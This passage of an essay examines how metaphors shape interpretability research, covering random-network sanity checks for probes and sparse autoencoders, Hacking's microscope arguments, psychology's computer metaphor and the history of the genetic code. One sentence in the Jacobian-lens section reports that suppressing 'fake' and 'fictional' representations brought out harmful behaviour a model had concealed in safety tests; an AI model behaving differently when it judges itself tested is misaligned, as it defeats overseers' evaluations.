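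Another way to check an instrument is to point it at something in which it should find nothing. In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain where activity seemed to respond to the photographs. The analysis tested thousands of small volumes of the brain separately without correcting for the number of tests. With a threshold of one in a thousand, about eight in 8,000 such tests will pass by chance. An MRI image of brain activity is the output of a statistical procedure, so Amodei's comparison with a scanner fits interpretability better in this respect than the comparison with a microscope.

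Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar test on saliency maps in 2018. They replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random numbers, one layer after another, starting nearest the output. The maps should have changed as the classifier lost its ability to recognise anything, and with some methods they did. But guided backpropagation still outlined the object after the researchers had scrambled the upper layers. The outlines looked much like those from a simple edge detector, which uses no trained classifier. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily have mistaken them for explanations.

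*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to the language model BERT. The researchers gave BERT random weights and averaged its activations over each of 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple classifier trained on these averages could tell positive from negative sentences better than chance. They then compared the trained BERT with 100 randomised copies, using 1,000 sentences. Classifiers did much better than chance on every layer of the trained model, but on no layer did they do significantly better than on the same layer of the random copies. When the task was to identify parts of speech, they did significantly better only on the trained model's middle layers.

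To calculate the p-value, the test counts how many random copies do at least as well as the trained model, adds one, and divides by the number of copies plus one. If none of the 100 copies does as well, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The test does not show that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment. A network with random weights still passes on information about which words a sentence contains, and a word like "awful" is a good clue to sentiment. The classifier's success shows that the information is available in the activations, but this is weaker evidence of what the model learned or uses than people have often assumed.

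Sparse autoencoders have the same difficulty. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. For each of 100 entries per autoencoder, a language model wrote an explanation, then used it to judge whether the words marked in a set of passages were the ones that activated the entry.

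For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. In a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token fresh random numbers every time it appeared, and the scores fell nearly to chance. The random versions of the smallest model scored lower than the trained one, which fits the clear difference Bricken and colleagues had reported for their one-layer transformer.

The control shows that the autoencoders' entries did not come from pure noise. Text contains many rare words that recur, and a network with random weights may preserve that pattern, so an entry could reflect something real about the text without reflecting anything the model had learned. The network would then be the instrument and the text the specimen, much as in "microscope AI", except that this network is untrained.

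Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random models that the explanation scores did not reflect. In trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models entries tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. The same autoencoders can therefore reveal an effect of training, depending on what researchers measure.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the autoencoder rather than the model. They first tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, top-k, recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that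 an autoencoder has found the features that produced the data, even when the data were built from a known set of features.

They then trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 while holding some parts at or near random values. These versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's knowledge. However, one version let each direction move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point. In a space with thousands of dimensions, such a direction can get within about 53 degrees of almost any target, far closer than chance. The scores therefore don't show that random directions are just as good, though they still cannot show that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

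### How biologists tell a structure from an artefact

Real microscopes also depend on preparation and processing, yet biologists trust them. The philosopher Ian Hacking explained why in a 1981 paper, *Do We See Through a Microscope?* People learn to see through a microscope by doing things with it as well as by looking, such as injecting fluid into a cell and watching what happens. Hacking thought such interventions convince biologists more than the theory of how the instrument works does.

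Hacking also argued from agreement between instruments that rely on different physics. Small dense bodies in blood platelets appear under both an electron microscope and a light microscope that detects fluorescence. If they were artefacts, two unrelated processes would have to produce the same false pattern in the same places, which would be an extraordinary coincidence. He also described a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square. Technicians draw the grid at a readable size and then shrink it, so they know what a microscope should show.

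Toy networks with known mechanisms are the closest thing interpretability has to these grids. In both Olah's absolute-value network and the hand-built two-layer network, a transcoder reproduced the output but got the mechanism wrong. Unlike a test on a random network, a test on a network whose mechanism is known can show which mistake a tool makes.

The mesosome shows that an artefact can go unrecognised for years. From the 1950s, biologists looking at bacteria through electron microscopes saw pouches folded inward from the cell membrane. They named the pouches mesosomes and proposed that they helped with respiration or cell division. But they had treated the cells with chemicals to preserve them. When researchers froze bacteria very quickly instead, the pouches were much smaller or missing. By the mid-1980s most biologists had concluded that the chemical treatment produced the pouches.

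Many laboratories had seen mesosomes, but their agreement was weak evidence that the structures were real while they shared the step that caused the artefact. The historian Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that the episode was messier than Hacking's account would suggest, because different preparations gave conflicting results and biologists had to decide which to trust. Independent methods still exposed the artefact, though not quickly or automatically.

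Two sparse autoencoders with different starting weights are not independent instruments in Hacking's sense, because they share a design and a sparsity penalty. A transcoder and a sparse autoencoder are somewhat more independent, but both are trained to use few features in their descriptions. Reading a network's weights, or testing it with new inputs, gives a better check because neither requires assuming that a good description uses few features.

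### Which results pass Hacking's test?

The curve detectors in InceptionV1 support the microscope comparison best, because researchers have built working copies of them by hand as well as finding pictures that strongly activate them. A fault in the pictures would not also produce a working copy. Olah and colleagues reported similar evidence for high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth areas on the other. They had not expected to find these detectors, so they are less likely to have simply seen what they were looking for.

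The account of arithmetic in Haiku also predicts the effects of interventions fairly well. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6 when the model was adding 36 and 59, and it answered 98, as if the last digits had been 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Because of this mismatch, they warn readers not to make too much of the first result.

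Other teams studied addition through individual neurons and through the geometry of number representations. Ameisen and colleagues consider these accounts broadly compatible with their own, since in all three a model combines rough magnitudes with exact final digits to get an answer. The methods are different enough for the agreement to count as evidence. However, the other teams did not study Haiku, so the comparison is looser than one between two microscope images of the same platelet.

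Replacing the Texas features with California features passes the intervention part of the test, because it changed Haiku's own answer. It isn't a check by an independent instrument, though, because the researchers used the same transcoder to find the features and to edit them. In their broader validation of such graphs, a feature's calculated influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating it in the original model. When they made a change in the adjusted replacement, the effects one layer later pointed in much the same direction as in the original (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over later layers.

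These tests were also coarser than the graphs. Researchers usually changed whole groups of features and reported the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Such an experiment can confirm that a group has roughly the expected effect, but it provides little evidence about whether each arrow in the graph is right.

The label on a sparse autoencoder entry often rests on the passages that activate the entry most strongly and an automatic explanation score. This support is weak, partly because Heap and colleagues obtained similar scores from random networks. The Arabic-script entry that Bricken and colleagues studied is better supported, because they also removed the entry and measured the effect on the model's predictions.

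The Jacobian lens is harder to judge. To fit it, researchers calculate how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the model's final layer, at that point in the text and later, and average the result over 1,000 prompts. For a new activation, the lens ranks the tokens that such an activation tends to make the model output. When a prompt asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the readings included "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. But the lens can only return tokens from the model's vocabulary, so a concept without a one-token name may appear under a misleading word or not at all. The readings are also mostly meaningless in about the first third of the model's layers.

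When the researchers suppressed the representations that the lens picks out, the model could still write fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. In some safety tests, suppressing representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional" brought out harmful behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed. These interventions provide much better evidence than a list of suggestive words.

Outside checks have been mixed. In the commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), which Anthropic published with the paper, Neel Nanda reports replicating some of the findings on an open-weight model. Hugging Face also reproduced a small example, but another researcher reported a failed replication on GPT-2. GPT-2 is far smaller and older than the models in the original work, and may lack abilities that the lens depends on. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* concludes that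 the lens finds something significant but warns that it is easy to overinterpret results after the fact. All these replications used the same kind of lens, so they test whether the findings recur in other models but don't check them with an independent instrument.

The latest refinement, the J++ lens, makes an independent check more important. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some positions in the text had added noise to the earlier lens's average. The J++ lens mostly discards groups of activations that give poor readings and filters out words its developers consider spurious. It was better at finding intermediate steps in their tests. But filtering out senseless words will also make the output look more sensible when the lens is wrong, so researchers need tests with known intermediate steps, and comparisons with random networks, to tell whether the lens is more accurate or its output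 only looks cleaner.

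## What happened when psychology took the mind to be a computer?

Most metaphors in interpretability are less than ten years old, so it is too early to know how they will turn out. Psychologists have compared the mind to a digital computer since the 1950s, which is long enough to see what the comparison helped them find and which of its assumptions they later had to revise.

### Ninety years of mental metaphors

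Dedre Gentner, who proposed that people transfer relations and drop attributes in analogies, also studied her own field's metaphors. For *The Evolution of Mental Metaphors in Psychology*, Gentner and Grudin (1985) read nine issues of *Psychological Review*, spaced about a decade apart from 1894 to 1975. They recorded all 265 metaphors that explained something mental by comparing it to something non-mental.

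*Ninety Years of Mental Metaphors*, an earlier version of Gentner and Grudin's study, sorts the 265 metaphors by type. They came from 48 of the 68 articles in those issues. Seventy-one were worn phrases such as "mental health". Of the livelier ones, 61 were spatial, 23 likened ideas or the mind to living creatures, and 16 drew on the nervous system. One author wrote in 1894 that memory moves more easily from a name to a person than the reverse, as a fish swims more easily downriver. The largest group, 80 metaphors, compared the mind to a system with lawful interactions between its parts. Only 5 of these came from the earliest third of the sample. Later authors compared the nervous system to a switchboard and hearing to an electronic filter, and in the most recent issues computers were the dominant source.

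The sample is small, and Gentner and Grudin counted each term of an extended metaphor separately, so one author fond of metaphor could raise a whole decade's total. The trend is therefore more reliable than the exact numbers.

Gentner and Grudin suggested that psychologists came to prefer system metaphors because they yield chains of predictions. In one learning theory from 1955, the rate of learning is θ = r/(r + i), where r is the number of relevant elements in a situation and i the number of irrelevant ones. With three relevant elements and one irrelevant one, θ is 0.75, and adding two more irrelevant elements should lower it to 0.5. The fish metaphor yields no comparable predictions. But Gentner and Grudin declined to conclude that the newer metaphors were better, because they were writing in the same period those metaphors came from.

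Memory metaphors changed less than these counts suggest. In 1980 the psychologist Henry Roediger listed 36 of them, dating from Plato onwards. *Memory metaphors and the real-life/laboratory controversy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) quotes his conclusion that no other general view rivalled the idea that people store memories in a mental space and search for them there. Roediger's *Implicit and explicit memory models* adds that almost all formal theories of memory shared this assumption with the everyday view. A psychologist could compare memory to a computer instead of a library and still think of remembering as finding a stored item.

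### Laboratory tools that became theories

In *From Tools to Theories*, Gerd Gigerenzer (1991) traced the new metaphors to the tools psychologists used in their laboratories. He argued that scientists who use a tool every day begin to think of their subject as working like the tool, and that colleagues accept the resulting theory more readily if they use the tool too. His main example was inferential statistics, the methods for deciding whether a result in a sample reflects a real effect. Few experimental psychologists used these methods before 1940, but by 1955 more than 80% of experimental articles in leading journals did.

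Since the nineteenth century, psychologists had held that a person hears a faint tone if its effect on the nervous system exceeds a threshold. In 1954 Tanner and Swets proposed that the mind works like a statistician, choosing between two hypotheses, "noise" and "noise plus tone", after weighing how bad it would be to miss a tone or to report one that was not there.

An invented example shows what this changed. Two people each listen to 100 faint tones and 100 silences. Anna reports hearing something on 90 of the tones and 40 of the silences, and Ben on 60 of the tones and 10 of the silences. Someone who counts only detected tones will conclude that Anna has better hearing. The new theory measures sensitivity as

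d′ = z(share of tones reported) − z(share of silences reported)

where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. For Anna this is 1.28 − (−0.25), and for Ben 0.25 − (−1.28), so both score 1.53. They hear equally well, but Anna is readier to say yes.

As far as Gigerenzer could tell, psychologists had not commonly collected data on both kinds of error before they adopted the statistics. Tanner and Swets admitted that their theory seemed inconsistent with much of the existing data, so they can hardly have derived it from those data. This is an unusually clear case of a comparison changing which experiments people ran.

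In 1967, Harold Kelley proposed that ordinary people find causes by an unconscious version of the analysis of variance, a technique that divides the variation in results among possible causes. By then, about 70% of experimental articles used the technique. Earlier researchers had shown people moving dots and asked whether one seemed to push another. Kelley's followers instead told people how often events occurred, because an analysis of variance needs such data.

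Gigerenzer's other evidence concerns two psychologists who worked before the idea was accepted. In 1927 Louis Thurstone published a model of perceptual judgement that was mathematically equivalent to the later theory of detection, but he never took it to mean that the mind works like a statistician. Egon Brunswik did make that comparison in the 1940s, and his colleagues rejected it. His statistician used correlation, which belonged to a rival branch of psychology and which one critic called "an instrument of the devil". These are only two cases, however, and Gigerenzer concedes that Brunswik took years to state the analogy clearly, which may also have put readers off.

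Along with the mathematics, psychologists adopted the assumption that statistics gives a single right answer to every problem. Their textbooks presented it that way, and Gigerenzer found the same assumption in research on faulty reasoning. In a well-known problem, 15% of a city's cabs are Blue and the rest Green, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that a cab in an accident was Blue. The researchers calculated the probability that it was Blue as 0.15 × 0.8 / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2), or 41%, and treated the usual reply of 80% as an error. They overlooked the possibility that participants were answering a different, defensible question. Someone who does not think the city's mix of cabs is the right starting point, and begins with even odds, gets 80% from the same formula.

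### Herbert Simon's computer

In *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that Simon, an economist and psychologist, learned to program an IBM 701 in the summer of 1954 and later that summer began to think of people and computers as systems that manipulate symbols. He and Allen Newell then wrote programs that were meant to solve problems as people do. In describing one program, a model of learning, Simon wrote that because computers do one thing at a time, "it was natural to hypothesize the same seriality in human beings".

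In Hesse's terms, seriality was part of the neutral analogy, and there was nothing wrong with testing it. But the computer gave little reason to expect seriality in the mind, because engineers had made early machines serial for reasons unrelated to brains.

Computers resembled minds partly because people had designed them to do human work. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised the calculation of huge mathematical tables like work in a factory, with 70 or 80 unskilled people doing only addition and subtraction. Charles Babbage designed his mechanical computers to replace such workers. Simon later used the computer, a descendant of Babbage's machines, as a model of the individual mind. Before their first program ran on a computer, he and Newell tested it by having Simon's wife, his children and some students each act as one subroutine.

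Gigerenzer and Goldstein argue that other psychologists accepted the comparison only once they had computers of their own. At Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies in 1965–66, the computer was in use for 83 hours in an average week, and 56 of those hours were spent on debugging and maintenance. As late as 1969, the centre had run no simulations of thinking. Interest grew when personal computers arrived in the late 1970s.

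This fits simulation better than computer vocabulary. Computer metaphors were already prominent in Gentner and Grudin's sample, which ends in 1975, two years before the Apple II went on sale. Most psychologists who talked about stores and processing in 1970 had probably never programmed a model.

Simon read the argument in manuscript and found it congenial but "a bit too one-sided". He pointed out that engineers and mathematicians had the same machines and did not see them as models of thought. He thought only people who were already wondering how humans process information could have seen them that way, and his own group had been studying decisions in organisations. The objection is serious because it compares people who had the same tool but different ideas.

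He also refused to call the comparison a metaphor, arguing that a program is a theory in the same way as a set of equations in physics. A program does commit its author to definite steps, and Newell and Simon checked theirs against recordings of people thinking aloud. But Simon claimed more than that. In 1957 he announced that machines now existed that think, learn and create. The mathematician Richard Bellman called it irresponsible to use such words of machines without saying what they meant, a complaint McDermott repeated almost twenty years later. Simon and Newell replied that they meant the words in the same sense as when they are applied to people. Simon also predicted that within ten years most psychological theories would take the form of programs or statements about programs, but this did not happen.

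### Stores, stages and unreliable witnesses

The best-known product of the computer comparison is the memory model that Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin published in 1968. As *Metamemory* summarises it, information passes from a sensory register to a short-term store and then to a long-term store, and people lose it unless they do something to keep it, such as repeating it.

The metaphor was productive here because it led to a model specific enough to be proved wrong. If short-term memory is a single small store that all thinking depends on, filling it with digits should make reasoning nearly impossible. Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch found in 1974 that people holding several digits in mind could still reason, only more slowly. They replaced the single store with a controlling part and two supporting parts, one for speech and one for visual information. Their model still drew on the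 computer metaphor, so researchers could correct the mistake without abandoning the metaphor.

The idea that memory is a store was harder to correct. Koriat and Goldsmith argue that it shaped the standard experiment, in which people study a list of unrelated words and then recall as many as they can. The score is the number of words recalled, so remembering "hat" and forgetting "gun" counts the same as the reverse. Most studies of free recall ignored wrong answers.

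Laboratory tests that score memory by the share of events a person recalls would be a strange way to judge a witness in court. Suppose ten things happened during a robbery. One witness reports eight of them and adds four that did not happen, while another reports five and adds nothing. By the laboratory's count, the first witness has the better memory, with 80% against 50%, but a third of that witness's statements are false and all of the second's are true. Koriat and Goldsmith call the alternative a correspondence metaphor, in which memory is a description of the past and researchers ask how accurate the description is.

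Frederic Bartlett had studied such errors long before. For *Remembering* (1932), he had English participants read a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", and retell it after various intervals. They shortened it and made it more familiar, turning canoes into boats, for instance. Bartlett concluded that remembering is "an imaginative reconstruction" and explicitly rejected the idea of memory as a storehouse.

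Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed in 1974 that the wording of a question can easily change what people later report having seen. Students watched a film of a car accident, and some were asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other, others when they "hit" each other. A week later, 16 of the 50 students in the "smashed" group said they had seen broken glass, compared with 7 of 50 in the "hit" group, though the film showed none. A test that counted only correctly recalled items would have missed this effect.

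The computer metaphor was only partly responsible for the neglect of such errors. The image of memory as a storehouse is at least as old as Plato, and list-learning experiments go back to the nineteenth century. Koriat and Goldsmith claim only that the computer reinforced the older image, and they doubt that any psychologist of their time believed in a strict storehouse. Some of the correction came from within the new approach. Ulric Neisser's *Cognitive Psychology* (1967), which gave the field its name, took up Bartlett's view. Memory researchers also borrowed signal detection theory, in which false reports count as much as misses, and this helped them measure the errors that the computer metaphor had encouraged people to ignore.

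The evidence for reconstruction did not force anyone to abandon the idea of storage either. Critics cited by Koriat and Goldsmith complained that many psychologists read Bartlett as saying that people rebuild memories from stored fragments, which only changes what is in the storehouse. According to *Journeying to the past*, spatial models guided memory research until about 1980, when the idea of memory as "mental time travel" emerged and linked remembering the past with imagining the future. The storehouse metaphor gives no reason to study the two together, because future events cannot have been stored.

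Psychology has kept the vocabulary of computing longer than the strict version of the theory. Noba's teaching text *Memory (Encoding, Storage, Retrieval)* still divides remembering into the three stages in its title, but it includes false memories as well as forgetting among the ways memory can fail.

### Is the brain a computer?

Neuroscientists still argue about related metaphors. Barlow's neuron doctrine encouraged them to ask what each cell stands for, and many call the answer a neural code. Romain Brette objected to this usage in *Is Coding a Relevant Metaphor for the Brain?* (2019), which appeared with commentaries.

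One of his objections is that a neuron's response identifies something only under the conditions of the experiment. An example is the toy network that measures the contrast between two halves of a picture. If an experimenter always sets the right half to 1 and keeps the left half brighter, an output of 2 reliably means that the left half is 3. The experimenter might report that the output encodes the brightness of the left half. But with other pictures, an output of 2 could also come from 7 and 5. The experimenter can infer the left half's brightness only by knowing the right half's value and which half is brighter, and the output contains neither.

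Brette also objected that a code needs a reader who knows what the symbols stand for. In his blog series *What is computational neuroscience?*, he describes a person watching dots on a radar screen. The dots represent submarines to someone who knows about submarines, but they are only dots to someone who has never seen anything else. Similarly, a scientist can compare a neuron's activity with the outside world, but the rest of the brain has only the activity.

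Commentators disagreed about how much follows from Brette's critique. David Barack and Andrew Jaegle defended coding as a legitimate way to break a system into parts, and thought Brette had misdescribed the causal claims involved. Lee de-Wit and colleagues blamed the assumptions surrounding information theory more than the theory itself, and faulted researchers for not asking which part of the brain receives a signal. Their position seems more useful to experimenters, because it turns Brette's complaint into something they can check.

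In *The Brain-Computer Metaphor Debate Is Useless* (2022), Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap tried to settle the wider debate over whether the brain is a computer. They argued that in computer science, a computer is any physical machinery that could in principle compute whatever is computable, and by that definition the brain literally is one. In most other fields, the word means a man-made device that processes inputs one step after another, and the brain is not much like that. They advised researchers to state which definition they are using and stop debating the question.

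How a term is defined affects what follows from a claim that uses it. Brette makes this point about "algorithm". If the word means a sequence of definite steps, the claim that the brain runs algorithms is interesting and might be false. A broader definition, covering whatever happens between input and output, makes the claim true, but then nothing follows from it. It is a mistake to defend the claim with the broad meaning and then draw conclusions from the narrow one. Simon's inference from serial computers to serial minds needed the narrow meaning, so the fact that brains can compute things does not support it.

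### What carries over to artificial networks

An artificial neural network is literally a computation, so much of this dispute does not apply to it. Brette doubts that brains run algorithms partly because scientists measure neural activity over a stretch of time, and such a measurement does not determine what the brain will do next. In a transformer, the weights and the full set of activations at one layer determine everything that the later layers compute. Researchers can read and change any of these values.

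Interpretability researchers can test claims about internal processes that psychologists could only infer from behaviour. Bartlett had to guess at how memory worked from the way a story changed between tellings. Lindsey and colleagues could swap one state for another inside a model and watch its answer change, which psychologists could not do with a person's memory.

But access to a network's internals does not show which description of it is right. A network can compute in the broad sense without having the tidy variables of a written program. And Jonas and Kording found their misleading "Donkey Kong transistors" in a chip that was a computer in every sense.

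Brette's point about experimental conditions also applies to interpretability, because the apparent meaning of the BERT neurons changed with the collection of text. His point about the reader of a code applies too, since a classifier may extract information that the network never uses. Interpretability researchers again have the advantage here, because they can alter the supposed code and see whether the later layers respond.

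Researchers score sparse autoencoders in a way that closely parallels the storehouse view of memory. The share of the activations that an autoencoder reconstructs measures quantity, like the number of words recalled from a list. Accuracy depends on whether the entries in its dictionary correspond to anything the model represents. Quantity and accuracy can diverge as widely as they do for witnesses, and they did in the tests that Korznikov and colleagues ran on artificial data.

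Gigerenzer's account of tools fits less well. Researchers had proposed superposition before sparse autoencoders became their standard instrument, which looks more like Simon's version, in which people with an idea find a tool for it. But sparse autoencoders now supply both the list of candidate features and many of the scores by which people judge that list. In *Tools=Theories=Data?*, Gigerenzer and Sturm describe this kind of circularity in cognitive science, where a theory inspired by a tool can be tested with data that the same tool has shaped.

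Psychologists also drew a distinction from the computer comparison that interpretability researchers have made little use of. David Marr, who studied vision, separated three questions about any system that processes information: what it computes and why, what steps it follows, and what physical parts carry them out. In a 2024 paper, He, Achterberg and colleagues illustrate these with a cash register. It performs addition, it might do so by adding the last digits first and carrying, and it might be made of gears or silicon. They argue that interpretability research has concentrated on the parts, has begun to study the steps, and has mostly neglected what the system computes and why.

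Interpretability researchers borrow from psychology, as in Anthropic's 2026 "workspace" paper, but borrowing a name for a mechanism does not answer that first question either. He and his colleagues give the example of deception. Before looking for a deception circuit, researchers need to define what would count as lying in a language model and how it differs from an error. Reading every activation while a model produces a false statement will not give an auditor that definition.

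## What happened when genetics took DNA to be a code and a program?

Biologists began describing heredity in terms of information, codes and programs at about the time psychologists began comparing the mind to a computer. In *Who Wrote the Book of Life?* (2000), the historian Lily Kay connects this language to codebreaking and to the new sciences of communication, such as cybernetics and information theory. One version of the code metaphor was specific enough for an experiment to refute it within five years, which makes it unusually easy to see where the comparison helped and where it misled.

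### Information without meaning

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit called bases, abbreviated A, C, G and T. James Watson and Francis Crick worked out its structure in 1953 and suggested that the order of the bases is "the code which carries the genetical information". In *Rethinking the Meaning of Genetic Determinism* (1993), the historian and philosopher of science Evelyn Fox Keller calls this use of "information" a stroke of genius, but points out that it was a metaphor.

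A few years earlier, Claude Shannon had defined information for engineers as a quantity independent of meaning. If all four bases are equally likely, each one carries 2 bits, so a gene of 1,000 bases carries 2,000 bits. A mutation that swaps one base and ruins the gene leaves the total at 2,000. Biologists needed a word for what the mutation had destroyed, and according to Keller, people recognised as early as 1952 that Shannon's measure could not provide it. The metaphor still encouraged biologists to expect that the genome, an organism's complete DNA, already contains everything that development will produce.

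### How to get twenty from sixty-four

Proteins are chains of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. In 1953 the physicist George Gamow wondered how a text in four letters could determine a text in twenty. Single bases can specify only 4 amino acids and pairs only 16, so the words need at least three letters. But there are 64 triplets, 44 more than needed. Nothing in DNA marks where one triplet ends and the next begins, either, so a cell that started one base late would read a different message.

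Crick, Griffith and Orgel solved both problems at once in *Comma-less Codes* (1956), a note to the RNA Tie Club, an informal group of scientists working on the code. They published the idea the next year. They supposed that some triplets each stand for an amino acid (sense) and the others for nothing (nonsense), that a triplet read out of step is always nonsense, and that any amino acid can follow any other. These assumptions limit the number of sense triplets.

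1. AAA must be nonsense. If it were sense, AAAAAA could occur in a message, and a cell could find AAA there by starting at any of the first four letters. The same goes for CCC, GGG and TTT, which leaves 60 triplets.
2. The 60 form 20 groups of three, each with the same letters in rotation, such as ACG, CGA and GAC. If ACG is sense, ACGACG can occur, and it contains both CGA and GAC out of step. So each group can supply at most one sense triplet, or 20 in all.
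3. A set of 20 does exist. Put the letters in the order A, C, G, T, and accept a triplet if its second letter comes later than its first and its third letter doesn't come later than its second. That gives 2 triplets with C in the middle, 6 with G and 12 with T.

In the message ACA GTT, for example, the out-of-step triplets are CAG and AGT. CAG is nonsense because its second letter, A, does not come later than its first, C. AGT is nonsense because its third letter, T, comes later than its second, G. Every out-of-step triplet has one of these two faults, whichever accepted triplets are next to each other.

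The result was 20, the number of amino acids. Sydney Brenner, who worked on the problem with Crick, said that "20 became the magic number" and that people assumed any scheme that produced it must have some merit (Goldstein, 2018, *On Francis Crick, the genetic code, and a clever kid*).

The match was weaker evidence than it looked. Gamow had already got 20 by supposing that the order of the letters in a triplet does not matter, which gives 4 combinations with three letters the same, 12 with two the same and 4 with all three different. The mathematician Solomon Golomb complained in *Genetic Coding* (1962) that it was "all too easy" to get from 64 to 20 with almost any extra constraint. The comma-free argument also did not determine which triplets were sense, and Crick and his co-authors counted 288 possible versions of the code, according to Stegmann's *‘Genetic Coding’ Reconsidered* (2015).

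The 1956 note presents the code as an idea rather than a finding. It ends with the remark that the idea might have some biological importance, "but in any case it makes a nice problem".

### The wrong code and the right one

In May 1961 Heinrich Matthaei, who worked with Marshall Nirenberg at the US National Institutes of Health, ground up bacteria and destroyed their DNA, so that the extract stopped making protein. He then added artificial RNA, the molecule that carries copies of genes to the cell's protein-making machinery. RNA has the base U where DNA has T, and this strand was all U. ChemistryViews reports that when the mixture included radioactive phenylalanine, an amino acid, the new protein gave 39,800 counts per minute per milligram, compared with 40 to 60 without the added RNA. The triplet UUU therefore stands for phenylalanine, though it had been excluded from the comma-free code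 at the first step. Golomb also mentions that researchers had found runs of four and five identical letters, which refuted the code because no message in a 20-word comma-free code can have more than three in a row.

By 1966 biochemists had worked out the whole table. Sixty-one triplets stand for amino acids, and the other three mark the end of a protein. Most amino acids have several triplets. The cell keeps its place by starting at a fixed point and reading three bases at a time. Crick and colleagues had mentioned a mechanism of this kind in 1956, but they had no evidence for or against it and developed the other idea instead. Crick had also considered redundant codes in 1955.

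So they had thought of both parts of the right answer but preferred a more elegant one. The code metaphor alone doesn't explain that preference, because codes can be redundant. Goldstein describes a cipher that Crick's ten-year-old son invented in 1950, which used several symbols for each of the most common letters. Crick and a mathematician friend failed to break it in two days.

The dislike of waste probably came from ideas about good engineering. Golomb listed desirable features of a genetic code, including efficiency, self-synchronisation and protection against jamming, though he considered efficiency optional. In 1960 he had proposed a code of 24 six-letter words that would also correct errors, but the experiments of 1961 appeared to rule that out too. Engineers choose such features deliberately, but nobody designed the cell's code, so by Hesse's rule about causes, those features were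 a poor guide to it.

Comparing DNA to a code clearly steered the theorists, who spent years on the mathematics of codes before anyone could read a single triplet. Biochemists outside the RNA Tie Club read the first one, and few people attended Nirenberg's first talk about it. But the biochemists also needed the idea of a code, because feeding a cell extract a strand of pure U makes little sense unless the order of bases determines the order of amino acids.

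Historians and philosophers still disagree about the word "code". Kay considered it misleading, but Stegmann defends it because each "code" of the 1950s was a sketch of a physical mechanism, with claims about the template molecule or whether triplets overlapped. Some of these claims could be tested early on. If neighbouring triplets shared letters, only certain amino acids could follow one another, and Brenner showed that real proteins contain too many different pairs of adjacent amino acids for that. The comma-free code was wrong, but it was specific enough for experimenters to refute.

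### The program and the egg

The word "program" came into biology in 1961, in one paper by François Jacob and Jacques Monod and another by the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr. Jacob and Monod had found that bacteria have genes that switch other genes on and off. At the end of a review, in a passage they marked as speculation, they wrote that the genome contains "a series of blue-prints" and also a program for coordinating them. The word appeared in print after their experiments, so there is little reason to think the metaphor guided them, although Peluffo (2015), in *The “Genetic Program”*, suspects that biologists were already using it in conversation.

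It is also unclear what Jacob and Monod meant by "program". The word can mean a set of instructions for a computer or a schedule of events, as at a concert, and the historian Michel Morange has suggested that they may have meant a schedule. That would be a modest idea about which genes become active when. Mayr's version was much stronger, and by 1982 he was writing that genetic programs control "all manifestations of development and life". Jacob, who also came to use the computer sense, was more careful, saying in a 1979 interview that biologists had no idea what language the program was in and that it did not determine anyone's intellect.

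Keller traces the belief behind the stronger version to the 1920s, when American geneticists began to speak of "gene action" without knowing what a gene was. Thomas Hunt Morgan wrote in 1924 that the cytoplasm, the material around a cell's nucleus, was in a sense "indifferent" to development, because the genes controlled whatever it contributed. This way of talking was productive. Geneticists replaced the embryologists' question of how an egg becomes an animal with the question of how genes produce their effects, which they could study in much simpler organisms. George Beadle and Edward Tatum studied a bread mould and arrived at the hypothesis that each gene makes one enzyme.

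But it also led geneticists to neglect the egg. Some mutations in a female fly damage her offspring whatever genes they inherit, because she stocks the egg with materials before fertilisation. Geneticists had been collecting such mutants since early in the century, and the main instrument for studying them existed by the 1930s, but they left the subject largely alone until the 1970s. Then Alan Garen, and later Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and her colleagues, showed how much the egg's structure contributes to the embryo. Garen confirmed to Keller that the experiments had been technically possible years earlier. Geneticists even preferred to call the phenomenon "delayed inheritance", which made an effect of the egg sound like a late effect of the genes.

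This is good evidence of a blind spot, because researchers could have run the experiments for decades but didn't. It is harder to say how much of the delay the metaphor caused. Keller also blames rivalry between American geneticists and German embryologists, and an old habit of treating the egg as passive because it was female. Fly embryos were also laborious to study, while moulds and bacteria gave quick results. Researchers discovered the egg's contribution by studying mutations in the mothers' genes, so the later work showed that earlier accounts were wrong to start at fertilisation, not that genes matter less than people had thought.

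Keller describes how the language changed along with the research, from talk of gene action to talk of gene activation, in which proteins in the cell determine which genes are active. The techniques behind this shift came largely from molecular biology, so the older framing had helped produce the evidence against it.

### A gene for depression

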